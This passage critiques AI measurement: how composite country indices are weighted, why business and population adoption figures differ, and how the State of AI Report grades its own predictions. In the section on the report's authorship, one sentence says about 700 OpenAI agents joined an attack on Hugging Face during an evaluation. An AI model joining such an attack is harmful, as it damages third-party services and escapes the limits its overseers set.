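Patents show the same effect with larger numbers. China obtains the most AI patents, but The Korea Times reports 14.31 per 100,000 people for South Korea, 12.25 for Luxembourg, 6.95 for China and 4.68 for the United States. South Korea's rate reflects more than 7,000 patents. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people and only about 80 patents, so a single company's patents could change the ranking.

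### Turning many indicators into one score

The usual way to put model counts, patents and investment on a common scale from 0 to 100 is called min-max normalisation:

rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The total is a weighted average of the rescaled values, where s stands for a rescaled value and w for its weight:

total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

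Suppose an index covers only the United States, China and South Korea and has two indicators, the number of notable models and patents per 100,000 people. For models, the United States (59) gets 100 and South Korea (8) gets 0. China (35) gets 100 × (35 − 8) ÷ (59 − 8), or 52.9. For patents, South Korea gets 100, China 23.6 and the United States 0.

| Weights | United States | China | South Korea |
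|---|---|---|---|
| Models 60%, patents 40% | 60.0 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Models 40%, patents 60% | 40.0 | 35.3 | 60.0 |

Shifting 20 percentage points of weight from models to patents moves South Korea from last place to first. Counting patents per person was just as important, because with total patents China would have scored 100 on that indicator and South Korea 0.

Rescaling makes each country's value depend on the leader's, so a country's value can fall even when the country improves. China's notable models rose from 30 to 35 in the April correction, but if the lowest country has none, China's rescaled value drops from 60 to 59.3, because the American total rose by a slightly larger percentage. An extreme leader also pushes the other countries' scores into a narrow range. In 2023 the United States had $67.2 billion of private AI investment and China, in second place, had $7.8 billion, so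 China scores less than 12 out of 100 and the index hardly distinguishes between the rest.

### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford HAI's composite index covers 36 countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how it works. The index groups 42 indicators into eight pillars. It takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, then a weighted average of the pillar scores.

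| Pillar | Weight | Share of total | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | Papers, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Private investment, AI hiring |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | National AI strategy, AI laws |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Conference papers on the subject |
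| Education | 2 | 5.7% | AI degree courses in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Social media posts about AI |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | Gender balance of AI workers on LinkedIn |

The tool's makers attribute its weights to a panel of experts, made up of four senior members of the AI Index team. Each member proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. They considered both how much each subject mattered and how complete its data were. They thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave both low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. Three of the 42 indicators, including the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, have a weight of zero for the same reason.

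An indicator's weight in the final score is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share, and some of the results are strange. Notable models and median internet download speed each count for 3.7% of the total, and private investment counts for 3.6%. Whether the government has a national AI strategy, scored as yes or no, counts for 4.4%. A country with a strategy therefore gets more points for having it than the United States gets for leading the world in private AI investment. A government can raise its score by publishing a strategy, whether or not it carries it out.

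Under these weights, the correction adds only about 0.13 points to South Korea's total, by raising its rescaled value for notable models from 10 to 13.6.

If a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool gives it the median of all the countries, so a country that would have scored below the median gains from not reporting. The team normally requires data for at least 70% of the indicators, averaged over three years. Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey fall short, but the team included them for their strategic importance and advises caution about their results.

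With the default weights, the United States scored 70.06 for 2023, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. Per person, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29. Even in the ordinary ranking, Luxembourg came third in the economic section, less than one point behind China, because several indicators there are rates that don't depend directly on a country's size, such as the share of its LinkedIn members who work in AI.

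A year later, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) added data for 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. India came third with 21.59, behind the United States with 78.60 and China with 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 and the United Kingdom from sixth to fifth.

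But the 2024 release had ranked India fourth and the United Kingdom third for 2023. Compared with those ranks, India rose one place and the United Kingdom fell two. The later release recalculated 2023 with its own data and method, which is the right way to compare two years within one release. These changes to the tool lowered India's 2023 rank by three places, almost as many as the four it then climbed.

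Stanford HAI has promised another update by the end of 2026.

### The OECD.AI Index and a media ranking

The OECD (2026) published its own composite, the OECD.AI Index, on 19 February. It has a narrower purpose than Stanford's tool. It measures how far governments have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI. Its 28 indicators cover the five policies the recommendation asks of governments: investment in research, an inclusive environment for AI development, sound regulation, preparation of workers for changes in the labour market, and international co-operation.

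On its project page, the OECD proposed an index that would cover all ten principles in its recommendation and as many countries as possible, with results ready for a review of the principles in 2024. The index came out about two years late and covers only the five government policies. It compares only OECD members, so it leaves out China and India, which are second and third in Stanford's latest ranking.

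The OECD's staff prepared the index's method and discussed earlier drafts with delegates from the member countries, so the governments being graded had a say in how the grading works. The OECD saw official endorsement as an advantage because policymakers would be more likely to trust the result. Governments may be more willing to act on a poor grade if they have already accepted the method, but they also have an incentive to resist indicators that make them look bad. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for part of the work, and Stanford HAI had people in the expert group, so the two indices are not entirely separate.

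Tortoise Media, a British news company, publishes the broader Global AI Index, which ranks 83 countries on investment, innovation and implementation. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*, counts 122 indicators in the index and criticises it for including many that have little to do with AI and for not letting users change the weights.

| Index | Countries | Indicators | Who sets the weights | Purpose |
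|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 release | 36 | 42 | Four AI Index staff; users can change them | Compare AI activity |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD members | 28 | OECD staff, after consulting experts and governments | Track how governments carry out the OECD's recommendation |
| Global AI Index | 83 | 122 | Tortoise Media | Rank countries on investment, innovation and implementation |

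The top-ranked country can change depending on what an index measures. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece from the telecommunications news site Fierce Network, puts China first and the United States tenth. It acknowledges that the United States dominates in computing power and advanced models, but ranks countries on their ability to turn AI into productive capacity and keep control of the infrastructure. Those criteria are reasonable, but quoting the rank without them will mislead people.

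### Do adjustable weights answer the critics?

Puerta Pereira mainly criticises the Vibrancy Tool for having sparse data in some areas. Fattorini and colleagues largely agree. They concede that the ranking depends heavily on the weights, that an unusual value in one year can make a country's result differ sharply from its past results, and that the education pillar favours countries that teach in English. They plan to add averages over three or five years and have asked governments for better data.

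They answer objections about the weights by letting users choose their own, with a slider from 0 to 10 for every indicator and pillar. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, the institute's director of research, Vanessa Parli, calls this flexibility unique among national AI indices. Puerta Pereira also counts it as a strength.

No set of weights is correct, and weighting everything equally is also a choice. The consultancy Oxford Insights does this in its index of governments' readiness for AI. Under this system, an indicator counts for more if its group contains fewer indicators. Statistical methods can derive weights from the data, but Fattorini and colleagues point out that the results are harder to interpret.

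However, hardly anyone who hears about a ranking has used the sliders to change the weights. Outlook Business and Daily Excelsior both reported India's default score to two decimal places. In the 2024 release, only about nine points separated the third country from the tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can significantly reorder countries with such close scores. Stanford HAI could recalculate the index with many plausible sets of weights and print a range beside each rank, such as "third to eighth".

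## Measuring how many people and firms use AI

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts "organizational adoption" of AI at 88%. The 2025 State of AI Report finds that 44% of US businesses pay for AI tools, while the US Census Bureau finds that only about a fifth of American firms use AI at all. The last two publishers counted different groups of firms, so their figures do not mean that more than twice as many American firms pay for AI as use it.

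### The AI Index's 88%

The 88% comes from an online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025), 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations answered between 25 June and 29 July 2025. They came from 105 countries, and 38% worked for companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, as the trade publication IDM reports in *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. Respondents said whether their organisation used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, so a single team drafting advertisements with a chatbot would be enough for a yes.

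The 88% figure is therefore a share of respondents, not of organisations. Stanford HAI labels its chart correctly and warns that the results are self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive". But the takeaways at the front of the report mention only organisational adoption, so most readers will assume that 88% of the world's organisations use AI.

McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP to adjust for differences in response rates. If a country produced a quarter of world output but supplied half of the answers, weighting would cut its influence to a quarter. The weighting does not adjust for company size. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms. Companies with $1 billion in revenue are even rarer, but more than a third of McKinsey's respondents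 work for one.

McKinsey's long-term trend also needs a caveat, because part of the climb from 20% in 2017 to 88% comes from a looser definition of AI use. In 2017, a company counted only if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019, it had to have built at least one AI capability into its processes or products. Since 2020, using AI in a single function has been enough. Stanford HAI's chart labels the whole series with the current definition.

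McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and again found that nearly nine in ten reported AI use. This share can't rise much further, so McKinsey's questions about depth of use are now more useful. The share of respondents who said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

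### Official business surveys

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 1.2 million American businesses in rotating groups of 200,000. About 20,000 of each group answer in a two-week round, and their mix of sizes is close to that of American firms as a whole. In the round ending on 3 May 2026, 19.8% said they had used AI in the past two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate for the whole second quarter was just over 21%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper cited by TechInformed (2026).

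The Census Bureau changed the question behind this series in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about AI in any business function. A factory where only the accounts department used AI could have answered no in October and yes in December. The growth figures in Allen's note imply a rate of just under 10% in September 2025, and by the end of the year it was 18%. In manufacturing, the reported rate more than doubled between the old series and the new one, and most of that jump is surely due to the new wording.

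Eurostat reports that 19.95% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The rate was 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. The close match with the American rate of 19.8% is a coincidence, because Eurostat leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten employees, whereas the Census Bureau includes them, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five.

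The OECD (2026) reports that an average of 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025 across the member countries that have data, up from 8.7% in 2023. The 2025 rate was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones.

A survey by another part of the OECD, carried out between late 2025 and early 2026, found that 61% of the small and medium-sized businesses it surveyed in 12 countries used at least one application with AI in it. The OECD's official statistics for 2025 are much lower, at 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones, as Inc. Arabia (2026) points out. The survey's 2,018 respondents came through online platforms, so they were more digitally advanced than the average small business. The phrase "AI-enabled application" may also have led firms that don't think of themselves as AI users to answer yes.

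### Eleven firms, four answers

Even with perfect data, the share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers whose employer uses it. Suppose an economy has ten small firms with 5 employees each and one large firm with 450, for a total of 500 workers. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI. The large firm pays for it, while the small one uses a free chatbot. At each, 40% of the staff use AI themselves.

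| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of firms use AI? | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |
| What share of firms pay for AI? | 1 ÷ 11 | 9% |
| What share of workers have an employer that uses AI? | (450 + 5) ÷ 500 | 91% |
| What share of workers use AI themselves? | (180 + 2) ÷ 500 | 36% |

The 91% is an employment-weighted rate, which weights each firm by its number of employees. If the large firm stopped using AI, the share of firms using AI would fall from 18% to 9%, but the employment-weighted rate would fall from 91% to 1%. Weighting matters this much in practice because American firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers.

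Allen found a similar spread in three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of working-age adults, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is probably that the surveys sample and count different things. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), allows a partial check because it weights the Census survey by employment. Weighting raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and Atlanta figures. It could hardly have closed much more, because even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% told the Census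 Bureau they used AI.

Most of the gap must have other causes, and Allen suggests several. The Census survey asked businesses for years about producing goods and services, so they may still think only of substantial uses. Around 10% of them answer that they do not know. Executives may know more about what happens across their firm, but they may also feel pressure to say that it uses AI. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, so the true employment-weighted rate could be well above 32% or well below 78%.

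### Payment records

The State of AI Report's 44% comes from Ramp, a company that provides American businesses with corporate cards and software for paying bills. Instead of surveying its customers, Ramp searches their receipts and invoices for AI products and counts a customer as an adopter if it paid any amount for one in a given month.

The launch essay by Air Street Press (2025) described this as a share of "US businesses". The report's website, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), more precisely describes paid adoption "in Ramp's customer base". By September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, up 12.1 points from a year earlier.

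Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) concedes that the company's customers are more "tech-forward" than typical businesses. It also argues that its measure is too low because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. Both points are right, but having tech-forward customers raises the measure, and another set of payment data suggests that this effect is much larger than the undercount.

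JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) looked for AI payments in the accounts of 4.6 million small businesses that operated between 2019 and 2025. About 12% paid for generative AI in 2025. Among Ramp's customers with fewer than 25 employees, 50.0% paid for AI in September 2026 alone. Ramp's figure is more recent and covers more kinds of AI, while the bank's sample includes businesses with no employees. But the bank counted payments made at any time in the year, which should have raised its rate. A gap this wide is hard to explain unless Ramp's customers are very unusual.

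Ramp's data are much better for showing how much firms spend. In September 2026, the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. An adoption rate counts all these firms equally. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the company now puts more emphasis on spending because the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". That claim is premature, since even among Ramp's own customers, adoption would take more than three and a half years to reach 100% at the past year's pace.

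| Figure | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88%, McKinsey | Survey respondents | Their organisation uses AI in at least one function | 1,993 people, 105 countries | June–July 2025 |
| 55.9%, Ramp | Ramp's US customers | Any payment for AI in the month | Over 85,000 firms | September 2026 |
| 19.8%, Census Bureau | US firms | AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 20,000 responses | Round ending 3 May 2026 |
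| 20.2%, OECD | Firms in OECD countries | The firm reports using AI | Countries with official data | 2025 |
| 19.95%, Eurostat | EU enterprises with at least 10 employees | At least one AI technology | Official EU statistics | 2025 |
| 12%, JPMorganChase | Small US businesses that bank with Chase | Any payment for generative AI in the year | 4.6 million firms over seven years | 2025 |

### How many people use it

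For individuals, the AI Index's main figure is that generative AI reached 53% "population adoption" within three years. That figure describes the United States, as does the 28.3% in the next sentence, which ranks the country 24th in the world. Lynch repeats both figures in Stanford HAI's online summary, and SmarterX (2026) wrongly describes the 53% as "global population adoption".

The 53% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, according to a footnote in the Index. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the survey's quarterly results for Americans aged 18 to 64. The four readings for 2025 range from 48.0% to 55.9% and average 52.6%, which rounds to the Index's figure. By the second quarter of 2026 the rate was 61.8%. Respondents with jobs say whether they use generative AI for work and whether they use it outside work, and a yes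 to either counts them as users. The questions set no minimum frequency, so someone who opens ChatGPT once a month can truthfully say yes.

The 28.3% figure for the United States is Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025, based on telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker. At 53%, the United States would be third in Microsoft's ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, instead of 24th. The ranking is fair only if Microsoft's records miss about the same share of AI use in every country. The 28.3% figure is not evidence that fewer than three in ten Americans use AI.

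In OECD countries, 36.8% of individuals used generative AI in 2025, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). That figure covers people up to age 75. Only 14% of those aged 55 to 75 used it, compared with over 75% of students. The American survey stops at age 64, which is one reason its rate is higher.

The highest figure comes from the State of AI Report, whose first survey of AI practitioners found that 95% of respondents used AI at work or at home. Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* applied this figure to working professionals in general. The survey had 1,183 respondents between July and September 2025, and over 90% of them were highly educated. Air Street Press invited its own readers, who follow AI news, to take part.

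Such a survey can produce almost any adoption rate. If half of all professionals use AI, and users are 19 times as likely as non-users to respond, then 19 of every 20 replies come from users and the measured rate is 95%. Benaich states that the survey gives no adoption rate for the population. It is more useful for studying committed users, 76% of whom paid for AI tools themselves.

Surveys of workers also give different results depending on who counts as a user. In November 2025, 40.7% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week, according to Allen. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations.

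### Choosing a figure

The Census survey is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, and Allen recommends it. For the share of workers who use generative AI, Allen prefers the Real-Time Population Survey, and treats the Atlanta survey's 78% as an upper bound on how many have access to AI tools at work. Eurostat's figures suit comparisons between EU countries, though they omit the smallest firms. McKinsey's survey is most useful for learning what large companies do with AI after adopting it.

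Ramp's monthly figures can show a change in paid use long before a yearly survey does. But its published sample grew from over 50,000 businesses in the spring of 2026 to over 85,000 in the autumn, so some of the change in its figures may come from new customers.

### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies can see what people use their products for, which most adoption surveys cover only roughly. The AI Index reprints Anthropic's analysis of how people used its model Claude in 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up close to 40% of use throughout the year, while education and library tasks rose from 9% to about 14%. The share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 41% in January to 49% in August, which suggested a steady move towards automation, but then fell to 45% in November.

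Anthropic also compares countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 2% of the use and 1% of the working-age population scores 2. The score measures only Claude use, so a country where most people prefer ChatGPT will score low however much they use it.

Shares of use don't show how many people use AI either. If coding's share stays at 40% while total use doubles, the amount of coding has doubled too. Shares can also shift because the customers change. Among firms that track their AI spending through Ramp, Anthropic's share of spending on tokens, the units of text that AI developers bill for, rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in four weeks in autumn 2026. After a change like that, a new pattern in Claude's data could reflect which customers had switched to it rather than a change in how people work.

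*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) uses company data of this kind to argue that AI agents are spreading beyond programmers. It cites an OpenAI study in which use of the company's coding agent, Codex, grew fastest among non-developers, including legal, sales and recruiting staff. According to the chart's caption, this growth began from a small base. For example, a group that grew tenfold from 100 users to 1,000 would add 900 people, far fewer than the 50,000 added by a group that grew by half, from 100,000 to 150,000.

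## The State of AI Report and its record of predictions

Nathan Benaich released the ninth State of AI Report on 8 October 2026. Like earlier editions, it is a free slide deck on research, industry, politics and safety that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following edition. Neither the AI Index nor OECD.AI keeps a record of graded predictions.

### How Benaich and Air Street Capital make it

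By Benaich's count, the report grew from 156 pages in 2018 to 313 in 2025, but its team is small. Benaich and Ian Hogarth wrote the first five editions, from 2018 to 2022. The report's website lists Benaich as the sole author since then, but the 2024 deck also lists Alex Chalmers, an Air Street Capital employee who had previously advised big technology companies on policy. For the 2026 edition, Benaich advertised for a research assistant to work about 30 days for up to $3,000. The job included building charts, checking facts and organising the peer review.

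Benaich has no written rule for what goes in the report, whereas Epoch AI has one for its list of notable models. The 2024 deck describes itself as a collection of "the most interesting things we've seen". In the 2026 edition, Benaich writes that much of the work is deciding what deserves attention and debating the evidence with researchers and company builders. Some judgements are personal, such as the remark that Anthropic's Opus 5 was a step back from Opus 4.6. Including a result therefore reflects a well-connected investor's view that it is important, and the result may not be typical.

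Benaich also draws on the EA-rooted groups. The 2026 launch essay uses Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It also cites METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research in describing how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Outside experts review each deck. Benaich and Hogarth thanked 14 of them in 2021, including Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time. Air Street Press named 17 in 2025, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The lists give only names, so readers can't tell who checked which slides or what they objected to.

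### Independence and the author's investments

Benaich contrasts the State of AI Report with "vendor-sponsored reports" in *About the State of AI*. No AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but his firm, Air Street Capital, buys stakes in AI companies for $500,000 to $10 million each, so the firm has an interest in how investors and customers see AI.

The report is also part of the firm's public profile. Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* covers the investment portfolio and the report together. A widely read report can make founders aware of a venture firm before they raise money, which may be worth more to the firm than a sponsor's fee.

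Benaich and Chalmers disclosed in 2024 that, personally or through funds, they were investors in or advisers to companies whose work the report cited. They linked to the firm's portfolio page but did not mark the affected slides. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a review of the next edition by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the conflicts "unspecified". Hogarth also had conflicts while co-authoring the report, having invested in more than 100 start-ups by 2021.

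The 2026 launch essay is more open about investments. Benaich argues that robotics is close to its "GPT-2 moment", an early stage just before rapid improvement, and mentions seeing this through investments in Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. The essay gives three systems as examples, two of them made by Wayve and Odyssey. It also cites the protein-design company Profluent as an example of progress in biology and calls it a portfolio company. A year earlier, Air Street Press had credited Profluent with bringing scaling laws to biology in an essay that did not say whether Air Street had a stake in the company.

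These examples may well deserve inclusion. An investor who follows robotics closely will naturally know their own portfolio companies best, and Benaich attributes Odyssey's results to the company's own experiments. But a bias would mostly affect which competitors Benaich left out, and readers can't see those omissions.

The report contains a lot that is awkward for an AI investor. The 2025 edition said that eleven American safety organisations would spend a combined $133 million that year, less than the leading labs spent in a day. The 2024 edition predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall. Benaich's financial interest probably affects which companies the report includes more than whether it includes bad news.

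### The Compute Index

Besides the yearly deck, Air Street Capital publishes the State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, a set of charts about AI chips that it updates during the year. Some count the chips mentioned in research papers. Others show the number of chips in large data centres or the computing capacity that AI labs have contracted to use.

Zeta Alpha, which makes search software for research, counts the mentions. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that the total for 2026 will reach 49,339, with Nvidia's chips accounting for 91% of it. AMD's mentions nearly doubled, but only to 472. Apple had more, at 998, probably because many researchers run small models on their own Macs.

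The 2026 total is a projection, based on papers published up to 1 June and an adjustment for the rest of the year. Air Street Press concludes from it that the decline in 2025 was a pause. That may be right, but the data cover less than half of 2026.

Mentions of a chip in research papers are also weak evidence of its commercial use. Zeta Alpha (2022) acknowledged this but argued that researchers adopt hardware early, so their papers are a leading indicator for industry. Google's chips don't fit this argument well, because mentions of them fell by 7% even though Google and Anthropic rely heavily on them. The mentions fell because companies publish little about their largest models. The figures for chip start-ups are also less reliable because many papers that mention a start-up's chip have authors who work there.

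Air Street Press keeps an index of Nvidia data-centre chips by owner, which separates chips in use from those that companies are installing or have only announced. The distinction is useful because in July 2026 fewer than 5% of the index's Grace-Blackwell chips, one of Nvidia's newest types, were in use, and about 80% had only been announced.

The index covers only a small part of the world's AI chips. Its July charts showed about 620,000 Nvidia chips in use, equivalent to less than 0.8 million H100s even if each Blackwell chip counts as two and a half of the older H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, including chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI works from sales, while Air Street Press works from clusters whose owners have disclosed a chip count, and the biggest cloud companies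 disclose few. A national supercomputer may therefore rank ahead of a cloud company on a chart only because its owner published its size.

A single disclosure can also change the index's count suddenly. In July, the index counted 100,128 Grace-Blackwell chips in use and listed Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX, with about 110,000 still being installed. By October it counted 550,000 in use at Colossus 2 alone, based on a post by Musk. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* notes that a SpaceX prospectus from June had already listed 220,000 as online, so the July figure was out of date when it appeared.

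The October list also moved a French cluster of 13,800 chips, owned by the AI company Mistral, back to the "installing" category for lack of confirmation. The July update had described it as going live. Air Street Press gives the evidence for most entries, so errors like this are easy to find.

### The record so far

According to the State of AI Report's accuracy page, Benaich and his co-authors have graded 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, counting 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. They define a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

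| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
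| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The 2025 set did worst on full hits, partly because several predictions joined two events, such as a wave of opposition to data centres and its effect on the 2026 American elections. If each event has a 50% chance and the two are independent, both happen only a quarter of the time. Benaich defends grading every part of such a prediction, because a looser standard would reward a vague match with the theme.

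The State of AI Report also graded its election prediction too early. Americans voted in November 2026, but the report gave the prediction a partial in October because nobody yet knew the results. It had made the same mistake with its 2023 prediction of an investigation into a generative AI company over the 2024 election. It graded that one a partial in October 2024, saying there was still time, and the scorecard still gives that reason two years later.

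The authors' table of subjects stops at the 2024 edition. Adding the 2025 verdicts gives the following picture.

| Subject | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
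| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Talent and tools | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The State of AI Report concludes that it is better at predicting what engineers and companies will build than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year. Its weakest subject is investment, even though one of its authors is a venture capitalist. That category has only four predictions, however, so turning one miss into a hit would raise the score from 38% to 63%. The contrast between research and hardware is based on more data, though still not much.

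### Checking the grades against the wording

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and tells readers to be suspicious of the ones it marks partly correct. The ones it marks correct deserve more suspicion. The scorecard on its *AI predictions for 2027* page gives the wording of every prediction and a short reason for each verdict, but for ten of the 33 marked correct, the reason doesn't support everything in the prediction's wording.

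| Edition | What the prediction required | What the authors cited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A small model matches the record of 90.88% on ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters | A model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters |
| 2021 | Agents trained by reinforcement learning, using transformers, beat humans in large and rich games | "Progress in this direction" by two systems |
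| 2023 | An AI-generated song reaches the Billboard top 10 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | A song from before the prediction, and another at number 27 in Germany |
| 2023 | A large AI company acquires a maker of inference chips | Reported fundraising by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and chips that cloud companies design for themselves |
| 2018 | A major research institution stops publishing key work over geopolitical concerns | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's secrecy policy and OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 |
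| 2020 | The first model with 10 trillion parameters appears | A Microsoft demonstration of training at up to 32 trillion |
| 2022 | A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as DeepMind's Chinchilla | A reported 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4, or 9.3 times as much |
| 2022 | Audio tools attract more than 100,000 developers | Two companies that each claimed over a million users |
| 2022 | Dedicated AI alignment organisations receive over $100 million | Anthropic's fundraising |
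| 2025 | A major AI lab opens its frontier models to win over the US administration | Models from Poolside and Nvidia, and a commitment from Reflection |

The first four are hard to defend. The image recognition prediction set two numerical targets on ImageNet, a standard test, and Google's MaxViT model met neither. In the 2022 deck, Benaich and Hogarth wrote that MaxViT had "almost matched" the record and graded the prediction "Yes". On the same slide, they wrote that one of the two systems for the games prediction, DeepMind's Gato, "is not trained with RL" (reinforcement learning). The other system played old Atari games, which are neither large nor rich.

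The State of AI Report's verdict on its song prediction rests mainly on "Heart on My Sleeve", which the report said had already fulfilled it. That song came out in April 2023, six months before the prediction, so it couldn't fulfill a forecast about the following year, whatever its chart position. The only other evidence, the song in Germany, was neither on the chart nor at the rank that the prediction specified.

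The scorecard's note on the chip prediction contradicts the website's promise that nobody edits the wording of a prediction after publication. The scorecard prints the prediction as "acquires or builds", with the note disclosing that the 2024 deck had broadened it to those words. Under the narrower wording, there is no acquisition to support the verdict.

The other six are more debatable. OpenAI held back GPT-2 mainly for fear of misuse, not because of rivalry between countries, but a reader could accept this as close enough to the prediction. The 2021 deck acknowledged that nobody knew whether Microsoft's enormous models would learn better than existing ones, but today's scorecard omits that caveat. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research, but it is hardly a dedicated alignment organisation. The previous year's report had predicted that it would become a third centre of research into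 artificial general intelligence (AGI).

If only the first four stop counting as hits, the strict rate falls from 48% to 42%. If all ten do, it falls to 33%. All ten fit the authors' definition of a partial, so the rate with half credit for partials would be 50%.

Two verdicts seem too harsh. In 2022 the State of AI Report predicted that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on AGI. Nvidia invested in several, and the report scored the prediction as only a partial because there was more than one. It also gave a partial to the 2018 prediction that deep learning would keep its dominance, although the reason it gives begins with "Yes". Counting both as hits raises the stricter rate back to 36%.

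The LessWrong post *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* is more generous about the grading. It calls the report's self-assigned score of five out of ten for its 2024 predictions "tough but fair", and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the report could have claimed seven or eight. This fits the table above, which contains no predictions from 2024. The doubtful hits come mostly from the 2020 to 2023 editions.

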